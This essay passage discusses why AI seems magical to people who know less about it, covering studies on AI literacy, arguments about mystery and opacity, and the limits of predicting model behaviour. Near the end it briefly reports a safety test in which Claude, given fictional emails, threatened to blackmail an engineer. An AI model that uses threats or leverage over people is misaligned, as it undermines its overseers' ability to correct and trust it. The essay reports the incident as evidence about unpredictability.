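If magic in Hochstein's sense depends on what the observer knows, people who know less about AI should find it more magical. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and also tested whether these people are more willing to use AI. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more willing to use it. When the researchers asked 36 executives of a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the customers who knew more about AI.

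In six of the seven studies, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about AI. The first study compared countries using an index of AI skills. The correlations below are calculated from the published test statistics. A negative correlation means those who knew less about AI were more favourable to it.

| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
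|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Favourable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
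| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.17 |
| 7 | (same study) | The same preference, for other tasks | +0.11 |

The fourth and fifth studies also asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the fourth, participants who got ten more answers right out of 25 scored, on average, about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point magic scale, a correlation of −0.34. In the fifth, the correlation was −0.21. This part of the finding is fairly solid.

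The evidence that these people are readier to use AI because it seems magical to them is weaker. In the fourth study, seeing AI as magical accounted for only 10% to 30% of the link between knowing less about AI and being readier to use it. In the fifth, it accounted for about all of the link, but the link was tiny. Tully and colleagues also measured what people knew without changing it, so nobody knows whether a course on AI would make the same person find it less magical. They acknowledge this and leave it to future research.

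Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the third study and found that the link came mostly from tools such as image generators and sleep trackers. In the fitted model, the chance of never having used such a tool rises from 50% for people far below average in knowledge to 82% for people far above it. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the tools most like a programming agent, it rises only from 27% to 35%. This smaller difference is statistically significant under one set of controls but not under another. The reanalysis doesn't test whether seeing AI as magical explains the link.

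The fifth study has the most useful result for the argument from opacity. People who knew less about AI found it more magical, but they also rated it as less capable and feared it more. Their sense of magic evidently didn't come from thinking that AI does more impressive things, which supports Hochstein's separation of the two senses. The result also seems to conflict with the worry in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) that advertising the "magic" of AI may lead customers to overestimate it.

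The seventh study applies to programming only indirectly, because none of its tasks was writing an app. People who knew less preferred AI for jobs like writing an opinionated editorial, while people who knew more preferred it for jobs like checking facts. Turning a vague request into a program involves both kinds of work, since it requires guessing what the customer wants and getting facts such as dates right.

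Neither high scorers nor low scorers can explain how a model writes a habit tracker. But high scorers know that models learn from data and that a convincing reply needn't come from a feeling or a belief, and knowing this apparently makes the models seem somewhat less magical to them.

### Mystery and the observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2007 essay, *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, that his ignorance about a phenomenon is a fact about his state of mind, not about the phenomenon. His main example was vitalism, the theory that living things move and grow because of a special life force. Its supporters treated the mystery of life as a property of living matter. When biochemists later worked out how muscles contract, they removed the mystery without changing the muscles. His complaint about "emergence" is related.

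Whether something is mysterious depends on who is observing it. A card trick is mysterious to the audience but routine to the conjuror. A language model is unusual in being mysterious to everybody, but that is still a fact about what people understand, not about the model.

One can object that not understanding something is sometimes evidence about it. If thousands of capable people study something for years and still can't explain it, it is probably complicated. Yudkowsky could accept this, but the weather and the stock market are complicated too, so it doesn't help the argument that opaque models are intelligent.

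Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence* (2026), argues that the models involve no magic even though nobody has a theory of how they work. His evidence is that they fail as one would expect an ordinary physical process that learns from data to fail. They do worse on material unlike their training text and on events that happened after that text was collected. They also deteriorate if developers train them on their own output with nothing new added. A supernatural oracle would presumably not have these problems. Hochstein could agree with this, because he never claimed that the models break any natural law.

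Rao also lists three things that mislead people into seeing magic. First, some fields, including code, turn out to be so regular that a system can do much more with little information than anyone expected. Second, agents are very good at tidying. An agent that sorts decades of downloaded files seems to create order out of nothing, but a data centre has used electricity to do it. Third, people meet knowledge that is new to them but old to specialists, without the teachers and colleagues who would normally have made it seem ordinary. This third point fits vibe coding well, because a first working app from one sentence can feel like a revelation to somebody who has never programmed, though a programmer would recognise nearly every line.

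His evidence counts against the models being magical, but not against their being intelligent. As he notes, people show similar weaknesses, and nobody expects an intelligent person to know about events they haven't heard of.

### What opacity does limit

Opacity makes it risky to say what a model can't do. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, complained in the GPT-4 era that experts who couldn't explain the models should have been more cautious. Many had dismissed them as slightly advanced Markov chains, while enthusiasts credited them with supernatural powers. He then declared that the models could at most interpolate between things they had seen, which was a bold claim about a system he had just called opaque. We can show that a system will never do something only if we know how it works, as we do with ELIZA. Otherwise, a critic can report only what present models fail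 at, and such reports have soon become outdated. The failures at unfamiliar games in early 2026, for example, lasted about six months.

It is just as risky to promise how a model will behave. Axios reported in June 2025 that Anthropic couldn't fully explain why Claude, given fictional emails in a safety test, had threatened to blackmail an engineer. It also reported that AI companies don't think people need to understand a technology fully to trust it. Aspirin supports that view up to a point, because trials can show that a drug works long before anyone knows why. But tests are a weaker guide to language models than trials are to aspirin. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule and patients' headaches are much alike, whereas developers replace their models every few months and each vague request differs a little from the ones in the tests.

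A model's opacity matters less for program writing than it would for medical advice or a forecast, because the program itself is ordinary code that people can read and test. In a habit tracker, for example, a programmer can find the line that resets the streak, and a user who doesn't read code can set the date forward a day and see what happens. A developer who has checked one app can therefore promise a good deal about it, but very little about the next one the model writes.
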